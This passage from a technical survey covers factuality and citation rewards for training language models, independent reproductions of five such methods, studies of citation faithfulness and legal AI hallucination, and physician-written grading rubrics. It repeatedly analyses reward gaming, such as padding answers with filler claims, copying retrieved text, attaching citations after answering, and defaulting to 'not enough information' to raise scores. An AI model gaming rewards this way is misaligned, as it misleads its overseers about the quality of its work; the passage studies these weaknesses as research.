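### Rewards from the model's own knowledge

Another approach checks facts before training starts, so that training needs no search. In KLCF, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*) ask the starting model each question eight times, extract the claims from its answers and check them against a stored copy of Wikipedia. They remove duplicate and unimportant claims from the supported ones and use the rest as a checklist for that question. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates whether a new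 claim is true.

During training, an answer gets a higher reward for covering the checklist's facts, for not contradicting them, and for making claims that the small model rates as true. Suppose a checklist has ten facts, and an answer agrees with six, contradicts two and omits two. Its recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and its precision within the checklist is 6/8, or 0.75. The reward also includes a length penalty and a score for general quality.

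Li and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They report that it gave the best balance of precision and recall across their benchmarks, while rewards based on FActScore raised precision but lowered recall. The checklist discourages the short answers that a precision score allows.

But the checklist contains only facts that the model can already produce. If none of the model's eight answers mentions that a pesticide is no longer approved, the checklist will omit it too. The method therefore suits a model that can produce the relevant facts but does so unreliably.

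*Features as Rewards* (2026) takes its reward from the model's internal features, which are patterns in the model's calculations that correspond to particular concepts. This reward also doesn't require a search for every answer, but it depends on those features continuing to track the truth as training changes the model.

### Five methods rebuilt

The results so far come from the people who designed the methods, and almost all of them rely on automatic checkers. Amatya and colleagues provide an independent test. They rebuilt FactGRPO, KnowRL and three other methods:

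- **FLAME** gives the model supervised training on its own answers to factual questions, then applies DPO to pairs ranked by factual precision.
- **FactAlign** labels a stored answer as desirable if its F1@100, the combined score for precision and recall, exceeds the model's own average. It also labels individual sentences.
- **FAITH** samples several answers to estimate whether the model knows the fact, adds that estimate to the prompt, and gives a reward of 2, 1, −1 or −2 that depends partly on the estimate.

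They first tried to repeat each method in its original setting. None of the five fully reproduced its published results.

| Method | Measure | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | FActScore on biographies | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FLAME | Win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Change in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted questions, released model | 1.92% to 4.56% | 2.00% to 5.71% |
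| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH | Average gain in precision | +1.20 | +0.33 |

Some of the original claims held up. FLAME made biographies more factual than ordinary training did, though by 2.6 points instead of the reported 5.6. Contrary to the paper's claim, it also reduced helpfulness. FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points, but a retrained version scored below the starting model. The retraining left out a set of general examples, and the original paper also found a small loss without them.

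KnowRL was very sensitive to its settings. The policy ended up declining almost every question when it was trained with the learning rate in the released code or without an initial stage of supervised training. With that initial stage and the paper's learning rate, it declined only about 0.2% of questions during training.

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and gave every version the same tests. The first two columns below show F1@K for long answers, with K at 20 for biographies and 19 for Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual requests. These scores count only claims that are supported and relevant. The last two columns show the percentage of short questions answered correctly. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

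| Training | Biographies | Alpaca-Fact | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.325 | 0.500 | 3.4% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 0.324 | 0.492 | 3.2% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 0.326 | 0.478 | 3.2% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 0.291 | 0.500 | 3.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 0.342 | 0.489 | 5.2% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.036 | 0.012 | 4.9% | 17.0% |

No method improved substantially on the untrained model. FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 on biographies was statistically significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23. FAITH's precision on biographies also rose significantly, but only because the model had learned to answer in about one word, so it made very few claims and covered almost nothing.

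FactGRPO's higher accuracy on SimpleQA is misleading. After training, the model declined 41.4% of the questions, down from 81.2%, but answered 53.4% wrongly, up from 15.4%. Out of 1,000 questions, it got 18 more right and 380 more wrong.

Most of FactGRPO's losses came from supervised training, though, rather than reinforcement learning. Supervised training alone lowered the model's TruthfulQA accuracy to 23.6%, and reinforcement learning then lowered it only to 23.1%. The other methods followed a similar pattern. Across the long-answer tests, the final training stage changed precision and F1@K by less than three points. Amatya and colleagues think supervised training had already fixed the length and format of the answers, leaving little for the rewards to change.

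### Filler claims, evidence and human checks

The rebuilt FactGRPO model still produced answers like the one about Leon Wildes. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, an early version answered that it didn't know of him, then described what garden designers do. The main term gave this answer a score of 0.93. Across the biographies, the FactGRPO reward rose with the number of filler claims.

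Even so, the study doesn't show that the reward made padding more common. Among the methods that wrote long answers, between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies contained filler, and FactGRPO's count of 178 (36%) was the lowest. In the original FactGRPO experiments, adding the detail term raised precision but lowered the win rate, which is better evidence that training can increase padding. The rebuilt model shows that the formula doesn't penalise filler that is already present.

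VeriScore has the same weakness when researchers use it for evaluation. Counting only relevant claims as supported lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for the methods that produced long answers.

The choice of evidence had an even larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. The source also changed whether training appeared to improve precision. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant.

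Two of the study's authors also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. They took 50 claims from each version of the model, including the untrained one, and balanced the sample between claims VeriScore had accepted and claims it had rejected. They agreed that 24 of the 300 were not really claims.

VeriScore matched the two people on 84% of the claims they agreed on. They confirmed 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of its rejections, so about a third of the rejected claims had support. If these rates applied to the untrained model's biographies, the true precision of those biographies would be about 57% instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because the sample mixed several models and two types of question, but it suggests that VeriScore's error could be far larger than the differences between most of the methods.

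A reward with this error pattern would rarely credit an unsupported claim but would often penalise a good one. If the wrongly rejected claims tend to be specialised or hard to search for, training could teach a model to leave them out. The audit does not list the kinds of claim VeriScore wrongly rejected.

The automatic relevance labels showed a similar imbalance. The two people agreed with 99% of the decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of the decisions to remove one, so the filter overstates how much irrelevant material the answers contained. The human labels are also imperfect, as the two people agreed with each other only 78% of the time on whether web evidence supported a claim.

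### How far the failed reproductions reach

The common benchmark is a weak test of what these rewards could achieve with more training. Amatya and colleagues used one 8B model and trained only low-rank adapters, small sets of weights added to the model while its original weights stay fixed. They trained each method once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. They also used smaller training budgets than the original studies.

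This matters most for FactGRPO, whose rebuilt version trained for 400 steps, about 11% of the original run. Its average reward barely moved, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. Because the policy hardly learned to earn more reward, its test results are weak evidence of what happens when a policy does. KnowRL and FAITH had a different problem, since both train on short questions with known answers and half of the benchmark required long answers.

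The experiments with the binary reward also suggest that factuality rewards have an effect. Chen, Asai and colleagues used VeriScore only as a baseline, so they had no obvious interest in making it look good. Yet after 1,000 steps, it reduced the 8B model's errors in long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%, though with a marked loss in general quality. A long enough run can therefore change what an automatic checker measures. It is less certain that readers would find the answers more accurate, because people did not check the results in either that experiment or the original FactGRPO study.

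Amatya and colleagues did not rebuild the binary reward. The evidence for its larger gains and smaller side effects comes from the paper that introduced it. The experiments in that paper used two models from the same family and did not include medical, legal or agricultural advice.

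## Whether a cited source supports a claim

Readers can't see the documents that a verifier searched during training, but they can check a cited source themselves. *Attribution*, which means linking a claim to the source offered in its support, also makes verification easier, because the verifier can read the cited passage instead of searching for one. But readers need *evidential support*, which means that the source gives good reason to accept the claim, and a citation can look respectable without providing it.

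### Five ways a citation can fail

Lawyers have already run into most of these failures. Several of the examples below come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI tools for legal research.

- **Does the source exist?** A New York lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The invention can also sit inside a real document. One tool attributed a statement to a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not exist.
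- **Does it support the claim?** Suppose an answer claims that a court loses its power to hear a dispute once a certain bankruptcy deadline has passed, and cites *Kontrick v. Ryan*. The case is real, but in it the US Supreme Court held that deadlines of this kind do not have that effect.
- **Is it reliable, current and applicable?** A medical guideline may have been correct until its publisher withdrew it, and a judgment may have been good law until a higher court overruled it.
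- **Does the rest of the evidence agree?** A trial with 40 patients might find that a supplement shortens colds, while a systematic review, which gathers all the trials on a question, finds no effect.
- **Did the answer rest on it?** A model might recall from training that a tenant has thirty days to appeal, write that down, and then attach a page that happens to contain the same number.

The last failure is a problem even though the page supports the claim. If the legislature cuts the limit to fourteen days and the page is updated, a model that answers from memory instead of from the page will still give the old limit. A model that looks for a source after choosing its answer is also likely to pass over sources that contradict that answer.

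Checking whether a source is current can be harder than looking up its status. Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* instead of *Casey*. *Reynolds* is a later case that describes the *Casey* standard, and no court has overturned it. A symbol in the list of citations marked *Reynolds* as good law, so a program that looked up only the cited case's status would have found nothing wrong.

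*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, similarly distinguishes between a source that exists, one that supports the specific claim, and one that is adequate for the user's situation. It argues that citations, as usually displayed, often show only that the source exists, and sometimes fail to show even that.

### Entailment and confirmation

Evidence in medicine and agriculture is often too weak to entail a claim. A trial's results can make it more likely that a treatment works without proving that it does. Confirmation theory, the part of philosophy that studies how evidence bears on hypotheses, describes this weaker relation. In this theory, evidence *confirms* a claim if it raises the claim's probability.

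Bayes' theorem gives the size of the increase. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. To update them, multiply by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 0.30 probability that the supplement shortens colds. The small trial then reports shorter colds, a result three times as likely when the supplement works as when it doesn't. The odds before the trial are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 1.29, which is a probability of 1.29 / 2.29, or 0.56. The trial supports the claim but is far from establishing it, since there is still a 44% chance that the claim is false.

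Other evidence can then move the probability in either direction. Each row below adds one more item to the small trial.

| Added evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the supplement works |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.56 |
| A second, independent trial with the same result | 3 | 0.79 |
| A news article that repeats the first trial's result | 1 | 0.56 |
| The other trials in a systematic review, mostly negative | 1/10 | 0.11 |

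A verifier that reads only the cited trial would give the same verdict in all four cases. A verifier that counts supporting citations would give the news article as much weight as the second trial.

The formula also shows why a source's reliability matters. Suppose a web page states that a spray cures a crop disease, and so entails the claim. But if the site carries the same statement about nine in ten sprays that work and nine in ten that don't, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the page is no evidence that the spray works.

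Confirmation therefore better describes what a reader wants from a source, but it is much harder to turn into a reward than entailment. A model can test entailment by reading two texts. To test confirmation, a verifier would need a prior probability and a likelihood ratio for every claim, and experts rarely agree on either. The two standards differ less when claims are worded carefully. The trial report doesn't entail "the supplement shortens colds", but it does entail "one small trial found shorter colds". Rewarding entailment would push a policy toward the second wording, but wouldn't push it to mention the review.

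### How researchers measure attribution

The standard definition of attribution comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement is *attributable to identified sources* (AIS) if the system supplies passages with it and an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to these passages, [statement]." The listener judges the statement relative to a particular time, because the truth of a statement like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on when it is made.

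Rashkin and colleagues, like claim checkers, restore a sentence's missing context before they test it. If a user asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, they treat the reply "He was 25 years old" as a claim that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A Wikipedia paragraph that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports this claim, although the number 25 doesn't appear in it. Their definition of support therefore allows some arithmetic and common knowledge, and annotators can disagree about how much.

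Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether statements are true, and they leave source quality to other measures. A statement copied from a withdrawn guideline is therefore fully attributable to that guideline.

Asking people to apply this test is slow. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced a benchmark called ALCE, in which an entailment model takes their place. It produces two scores:

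- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, entail. A statement with no citation scores 0.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that are not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it does not support the statement by itself and the statement's other citations support it without help. If the citations together fail to support the statement, they all score 0.

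Suppose a model has three passages to draw on when it answers the earlier question about honey for a ten-month-old's cough. Passage 1 advises against honey before the age of one, passage 2 explains that honey can carry spores that cause botulism in babies, and passage 3 reports that honey eased night-time coughs in a trial with children aged two to five.

| Statement | Cited passages | Recall | Precision of each citation |
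|---|---|---|---|
| Babies under one should not have honey, which can carry spores that cause botulism. | 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| In a trial, honey eased night-time coughs in children aged two to five. | 3, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Honey also relieves hay fever. | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Most coughs clear up within three weeks. | none | 0 | – |

Citation recall is 2/4, or 0.50, and citation precision is 3/5, or 0.60. The first statement needs both of its cited passages for full support, so both citations count. Passage 1 adds no support for the second statement. Gao, Yen and colleagues do not require the smallest possible set of citations, because readers may welcome several sources for an important claim such as medical advice. They acknowledge that their rule misjudges some citations that support part of a statement.

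A model can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it. ALCE therefore also scores fluency and correctness to detect answers that copy too much or cover too little. A reward based only on the citation scores would not penalize these answers.

### Legal and medical tools in use

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research from Thomson Reuters. All three use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search finds documents and the model reads them before answering. Both companies had advertised this as a way to avoid invented answers, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

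The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them before the test, so that they could not select questions that made the tools look bad. They took 20 unchanged from *LegalBench* and 20 from bar exam practice material, and wrote or adapted the other 162. Of the 202 questions, 80 covered general legal research, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or date, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers entered each question by hand and reviewed the responses themselves.

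They called a response *misgrounded* if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it or did not apply. They counted a response as hallucinated if it was misgrounded or contained a false statement. If a response was correct but lacked citations for its main claims, they counted it as incomplete.

Each of the three tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without access to documents. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60% of the questions. Since it hallucinated in at least 17% of its responses, hallucinations must have made up about four in ten or more of its complete responses.

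A citation can link to a real case without supporting the claim. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case and gave a real citation, but a different judge wrote the opinion. If hallucination is defined only as linking to a case that doesn't exist, this response contained none.

The headline rates combine false statements with bad citations, so they do not give the share of citations that fail. They also describe products from the first half of 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the researchers finished testing the first. The study's definitions are less dated than its numbers. Magesh and colleagues count a case from the wrong jurisdiction as misgrounded even if its text matches the claim, so their review also checks whether the source applies, which an entailment model would miss.

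In medicine, SourceCheckup, by Wu and colleagues (2025), tested whether the sources that language models cited supported the statements in their answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, it found that valid links did not ensure that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model could retrieve documents. The main problem in both fields is therefore now real sources that don't fully support the answer, rather than invented references. To notice the error, a reader has to open the source and understand it, which takes the time and expertise that the tool was supposed to save.

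### Citations attached afterwards

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement and *faithful* if the model relied on that document to produce it. A model can instead answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that fits, which they call *post-rationalization*. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

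Nobody can directly observe which passage an answer came from, so researchers test it by changing the passages. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) rebuilt the experiment with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model read five passages, correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. They then added four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

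They repeated this for thousands of claims and added a control that the original experiment lacked by measuring how often the model cites the same passage without the planted words. In their main test, this rate is zero because they chose passages that the model had not cited for that claim. The control matters more in another version, where they planted words in passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited those passages somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, so the planted words do not explain the high rate.

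Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents trained from the same model. All three learned by RLVR to search for information and give a correct final answer. The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage, based on the combined published counts for three sets of Wikipedia questions.

| Model | Wikipedia questions | Web questions |
|---|---|---|
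| Starting model | 145 of 1,123 (12.9%) | 25 of 864 (2.9%) |
| Search-R1 | 127 of 947 (13.4%) | 29 of 699 (4.1%) |
| ReSearch | 134 of 1,121 (12.0%) | 30 of 823 (3.6%) |
| R-Search | 180 of 1,169 (15.4%) | 52 of 879 (5.9%) |

Training on correct answers did not make citations more faithful. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's increase on the web questions. The study could have missed changes smaller than about seven points. It also gave the agents a fixed set of passages, so it can't show how they cite when they search, as they were trained to do.

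A citation that moves shows that the model matches words when it chooses a source, but the model may still have used the original source when it wrote the answer. A model could also answer from memory, attach the best-matching passage and keep it after the change, and the test would count this citation as faithful. The 13% therefore measures something narrower than the share of citations that models attach after writing the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead be obeying an instruction to use the passages, since the altered one now contains words from the claim, but they did not check any cases by hand. That explanation seems generous in the Joker example, because four words at the end of a cartoon summary still don't show which role Ledger played in the film.

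ALCE tests more directly what happens when citations are added after the answer is written. On one set of questions, ChatGPT read five passages before answering, and its citation recall was 73.6%. When it answered from memory and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, citation recall fell to 26.7%. The answers from memory were almost as correct, containing 38.3% of the expected facts compared with 40.4%, so a model can apparently answer correctly without its citations supporting the answer.

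### Rewards for citing

GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2022, was an early attempt to train a model to support its answers with passages quoted word for word from web pages. Its reward came from a model trained on people's preferences between answers. Gao, Yen and colleagues automated the evaluation of citations in their benchmark, ALCE, because evaluation by people is expensive and hard to reproduce. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) then trained models to cite and measured the results with ALCE's citation recall and precision.

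More recent work trains *deep research* models, which carry out several searches and write a long report with citations. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained one with 8 billion parameters. Most of its reward came from rubrics, but an additional citation reward works as follows:

1. A model extracts the claims from the report, along with the citations for each.
2. An LLM judge rates how well the cited text supports each claim: r is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim with no citation gets 0 if it needs one and 1 if it doesn't.
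3. The judge also decides whether the cited text is relevant to the claim, which sets p to 1 or 0. A claim with no citation gets 1.
4. The claim's score is 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if both are 0.
5. The citation reward is 0.6 times the average claim score, plus 0.4 times the share of cited labels that match something the model retrieved.

In the honey answer, the first two statements score 1 and the other two score 0, so the average is 0.50. All the citations match retrieved passages, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.70. An answer whose citations are all real but support none of its statements would still earn 0.40. Once every answer in a GRPO group cites only real passages, though, they all receive this 0.40, so it no longer affects the advantages.

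The second statement loses no points for its superfluous citation, because the judge reads all the passages for a claim together. Sentences that need no citation also get full scores. If the claim extractor included them, six such sentences would raise the honey answer's average from 0.50 to 0.80 and its reward to 0.88, without improving any of the citations.

Shao, Asai and colleagues also anticipate that a policy could copy retrieved text to raise its citation score, a shortcut that ALCE guards against too. They let a model write new rubric criteria during training, so that the rubric can penalise copying once it appears.

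Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score across four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, and its score on a scientific benchmark that grades citations directly from 72.3 to 88.3. But the citation reward may have contributed little to these gains. The researchers used it only for the first 650 steps of the main run. When they split one training run into versions with and without the citation reward, the two performed comparably, and the researchers credit the rubrics for the gains. The model had also already learned to cite from about 16,000 examples of searches and answers before reinforcement learning began. Since the two versions shared their earlier training, the experiment can't show how a model would cite if it had never received a citation reward.

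Two methods from 2026 use the same 0.6 and 0.4 weights but differ in details. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) lets its judge rate a statement "partially supported" when a small portion of it contradicts the source. A sentence that describes a medicine correctly but multiplies the dose by ten could qualify. Under DR Tulu's scoring, partial support from a relevant source earns 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67.

*Dr.Credit* (2026) also checks whether each source supports the claim on its own, so a superfluous citation does lower the score. But some claims, like the statement about honey and botulism, need two sources together. If the judge requires each source to support the whole claim, that statement scores 0, although ALCE gives it full marks. Citations account for 0.15 of the total reward in *Dr.Credit*, and only 0.09 depends on whether they support the claims. A policy could make up for losing all 0.09 by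 raising its rubric score by 13 percentage points.

### Veri-R1: no evidence, no credit

If a small citation bonus is added to a larger reward, a policy can make up for weak evidence with other qualities. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies the citation score by the rest of the reward. Its models receive a claim, search a fixed collection of documents up to three times, and decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They must also list the passages they relied on, and annotators have already marked the passages that settle each claim.

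A correct verdict is worth 2 points, multiplied by a weight. If the claim is one that the evidence supports or refutes, the weight is 1 if the model found all the marked passages, 0.5 if it found more than half, and 0 otherwise. The model gets up to 1 further point for evidence, equal to the number of marked passages it listed divided by the number of passages that appear in either list. Following the required format earns another point. For a claim with three marked passages, the rewards are:

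| Verdict | Marked passages listed | Verdict points | Evidence points | Format points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 of 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Correct | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Correct | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Wrong | 3 of 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |

A model that guesses the right verdict from one passage receives a lower reward than a model that finds all the evidence but misreads it. In an experiment, one model trained without the weight began finding all the marked passages much less often after about 60 training steps. He, Qian and colleagues conclude that it had learned a shortcut to the verdict. Its evidence later improved but remained worse than when trained with the weight.

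Training a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters raised its *joint accuracy*, which requires both the right verdict and the right evidence, on all five benchmarks. On FEVER, a set of mostly short claims checked against Wikipedia, joint accuracy rose from 19.0% to 49.1%. The gain came mainly from claims that need evidence, rising from 5.0% to 45.7% on supported claims and from 1.7% to 46.7% on refuted ones.

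The results for scientific claims are less impressive. Joint accuracy on SciFact rose from 22.8% to 38.8%, but more than half of this gain came from claims with insufficient evidence, where the test does not require the model to find every marked passage. The trained model reached 90.3% on those claims, but only 11.4% on supported claims and 14.8% on refuted ones.

The reward encourages this pattern. If a model has found fewer than half of the marked passages, "supported" and "refuted" earn no verdict points even when they are right, while "not enough information" earns 2 points if correct. This may be a good habit for a doctor or lawyer, since a verdict without evidence is dangerous. But a model can also raise its score by answering "not enough information" more often, without finding more evidence.

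The method also needs a complete list of the right evidence for every training claim. He, Qian and colleagues used existing datasets and kept only the examples, roughly 70%, for which GPT-4o exactly reproduced both the verdict and the list when given the evidence. An open-ended question about farming or medicine has no such list. If someone wrote one, a model that found an equally good study missing from it would lose points.

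### What the rewards leave out

The next table compares these rewards on the five questions. The last row is a proposal by Khan and Bhuyan to plant words in an uncited passage during training and penalise the policy if its citation moves to that passage.

| Reward | Source exists | Supports the claim | Reliable and current | Rest of the evidence agrees | Answer rests on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
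| DR Tulu, *DEEPRUBRIC* and *Dr.Credit* (citation terms) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Veri-R1 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Khan and Bhuyan's proposal | No | No | No | No | Partly |

Veri-R1 gets "partly" for agreement because a model must find most or all of the marked passages, which discourages it from stopping at the first one that fits. Veri-R1 still wouldn't detect contrary evidence that the annotators had missed. It also doesn't test reliance, because a model that already knows the verdict can look for the passages afterwards and get a full score.

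Khan and Bhuyan have not tried their penalty in training. It needs no LLM judge, so it takes little compute, but a policy might learn to avoid the planted words without relying more on its sources. In their experiments, the words always come at the end of a passage, where they often make no grammatical sense, so a policy could learn to ignore the ends of passages.

Another approach to reliance is to make the model record its evidence while it works. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that analyse data by writing code. The model must attach each basic claim to a value that its code has computed, and list the earlier claims behind every conclusion. This rules out numbers with no calculation behind them. The model can still describe a real number misleadingly, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, so a judge still has to read the claim. Legal and medical answers are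 harder to handle this way, because a model reading a judgment produces no intermediate values for a program to track.

To keep cited sources reliable and current, a developer can restrict the model to a collection that specialists have vetted. Whoever maintains the collection then decides which sources qualify, instead of the verifier. The maintainer has to remove a guideline when its publisher withdraws it, and would also have to notice that *Reynolds* describes a standard that no longer applies.

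Conflicting evidence is harder still, because removing every source that disagrees would hide a real dispute. Shao, Asai and colleagues tested part of this problem with 47 questions on disease-causing gene variants, which they prepared with medical experts. They scored whether a report included the requested type of evidence and whether it discussed how its sources related to each other. They used these scores only to evaluate finished models. Before the scores could be used as rewards, specialists would have to decide for each question what kind of evidence counts and how a good answer should handle the disagreement.

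## Expert judgement and the limits of expert agreement

Specialists would have to define good handling of conflicting gene studies before anyone could reward a report for it. The other checks also depend on experts. Agronomists corrected the answers behind DG-Eval's golden facts, and law professors wrote the reference answers in *LEXam*. When the result of an automatic check differs from a competent professional's judgement about a drug dose, developers generally assume that the check is wrong.

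Using expert judgement as the standard is usually sensible. A doctor can notice that a reference answer is out of date, or that a true statement does not apply to a particular patient. The results of following the advice would be a better standard, but they take months to appear and often nobody records them.

Expert verdicts are *reliable* if experts who assess the same answer agree, and *valid* if the verdicts are right. Reliable verdicts can still be invalid, because doctors who learned from the same outdated textbook may make the same mistakes. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, write that "agreement has no strict relationship with the truth". They add that clinicians never see how a patient would have done under a different treatment, which limits what they can learn from experience.

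### How physicians' criteria become a score

OpenAI released HealthBench, its test of health conversations, in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares its own Chinese benchmark with HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes something a response should contain or avoid and carries between −10 and +10 points. For example, one response earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

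GPT-4.1 reads the response against one criterion at a time and decides whether the response meets it. The score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive points. A physician might write this rubric for the earlier question about back pain:

| Criterion | Points | Answer without the emergency signs | Answer without the advice to keep moving |
|---|---|---|---|
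| Lists the signs that need emergency care | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| Advises him to keep moving | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Suggests a painkiller if he needs one | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Says that most people improve within weeks | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recommends a week in bed | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **10/20 = 0.50** | **15/20 = 0.75** |

Word overlap gave these two omissions the same score. The rubric separates them, but only because of the weights the physician chose. If the physician had given the emergency signs 5 points, both answers would score 10/15, or 0.67. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for letting physicians set the weights without a stated rationale or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence.

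Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026 and graded the AI Overviews that appeared above the search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. An overview's score for accuracy and completeness was almost unrelated to the share of its statements that the cited pages supported (correlation 0.01). Errors in both measurements could hide a weak relationship, but citation support is clearly a poor substitute for the physicians' criteria.

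A newer version, HealthBench Professional (2026), has 525 conversations started by medical professionals and 1,135 criteria.

To test the grader, OpenAI asked physicians to grade some responses using 34 *consensus criteria* that apply to many conversations. It used *macro-F1* to measure agreement. This metric averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by always choosing the more common label. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on a random sample of 3,000 graded responses. GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians was 0.707, compared with 0.681 among the physicians themselves.

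The model therefore agrees with a physician about as closely as another physician does. But the test covers only the consensus criteria. In the study of AI Overviews, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria (85%) were written for a single conversation. The test does not measure agreement on those, which may be higher because they tend to be more specific.

### The same method in law and finance

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, recruited 182 professionals to apply the method to 500 legal and 600 financial tasks. The lawyers held law degrees, and the finance specialists had a relevant qualification or at least six years' experience. For each task, the expert wrote 10 to 30 criteria, rated each criterion on a six-level scale of importance, and then gave it a weight between −10 and +10. Experts could also specify the jurisdiction in the question, which avoids the problem in the earlier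 tenancy example.

A second expert reviewed each task, and an independent expert later accepted 93.9% of the criteria as accurate, relevant and well constructed. This acceptance rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that two lawyers would write similar rubrics for the same question, because approving a finished criterion is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

Two experts graded responses to 101 tasks. Their macro-F1 was 0.813 with each other and averaged 0.801 with o4-mini. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as the grader because it was cheap. In November 2025, the best models scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the hardest half of the tasks, they scored 0.39 and 0.37, respectively. Those results predate the current generation of models.

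### Where physicians disagree

OpenAI published the physicians' HealthBench grades, which consist of 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. They cover 29,511 cases, where a case is one response paired with one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They then fitted a statistical model that divides the variation in the grades into three parts:

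| Part | Share of variance | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the residual as noise in the physicians' judgement. But their model has no separate term for the case, so the residual also includes differences that physicians agree on, such as one response being plainly better than another.

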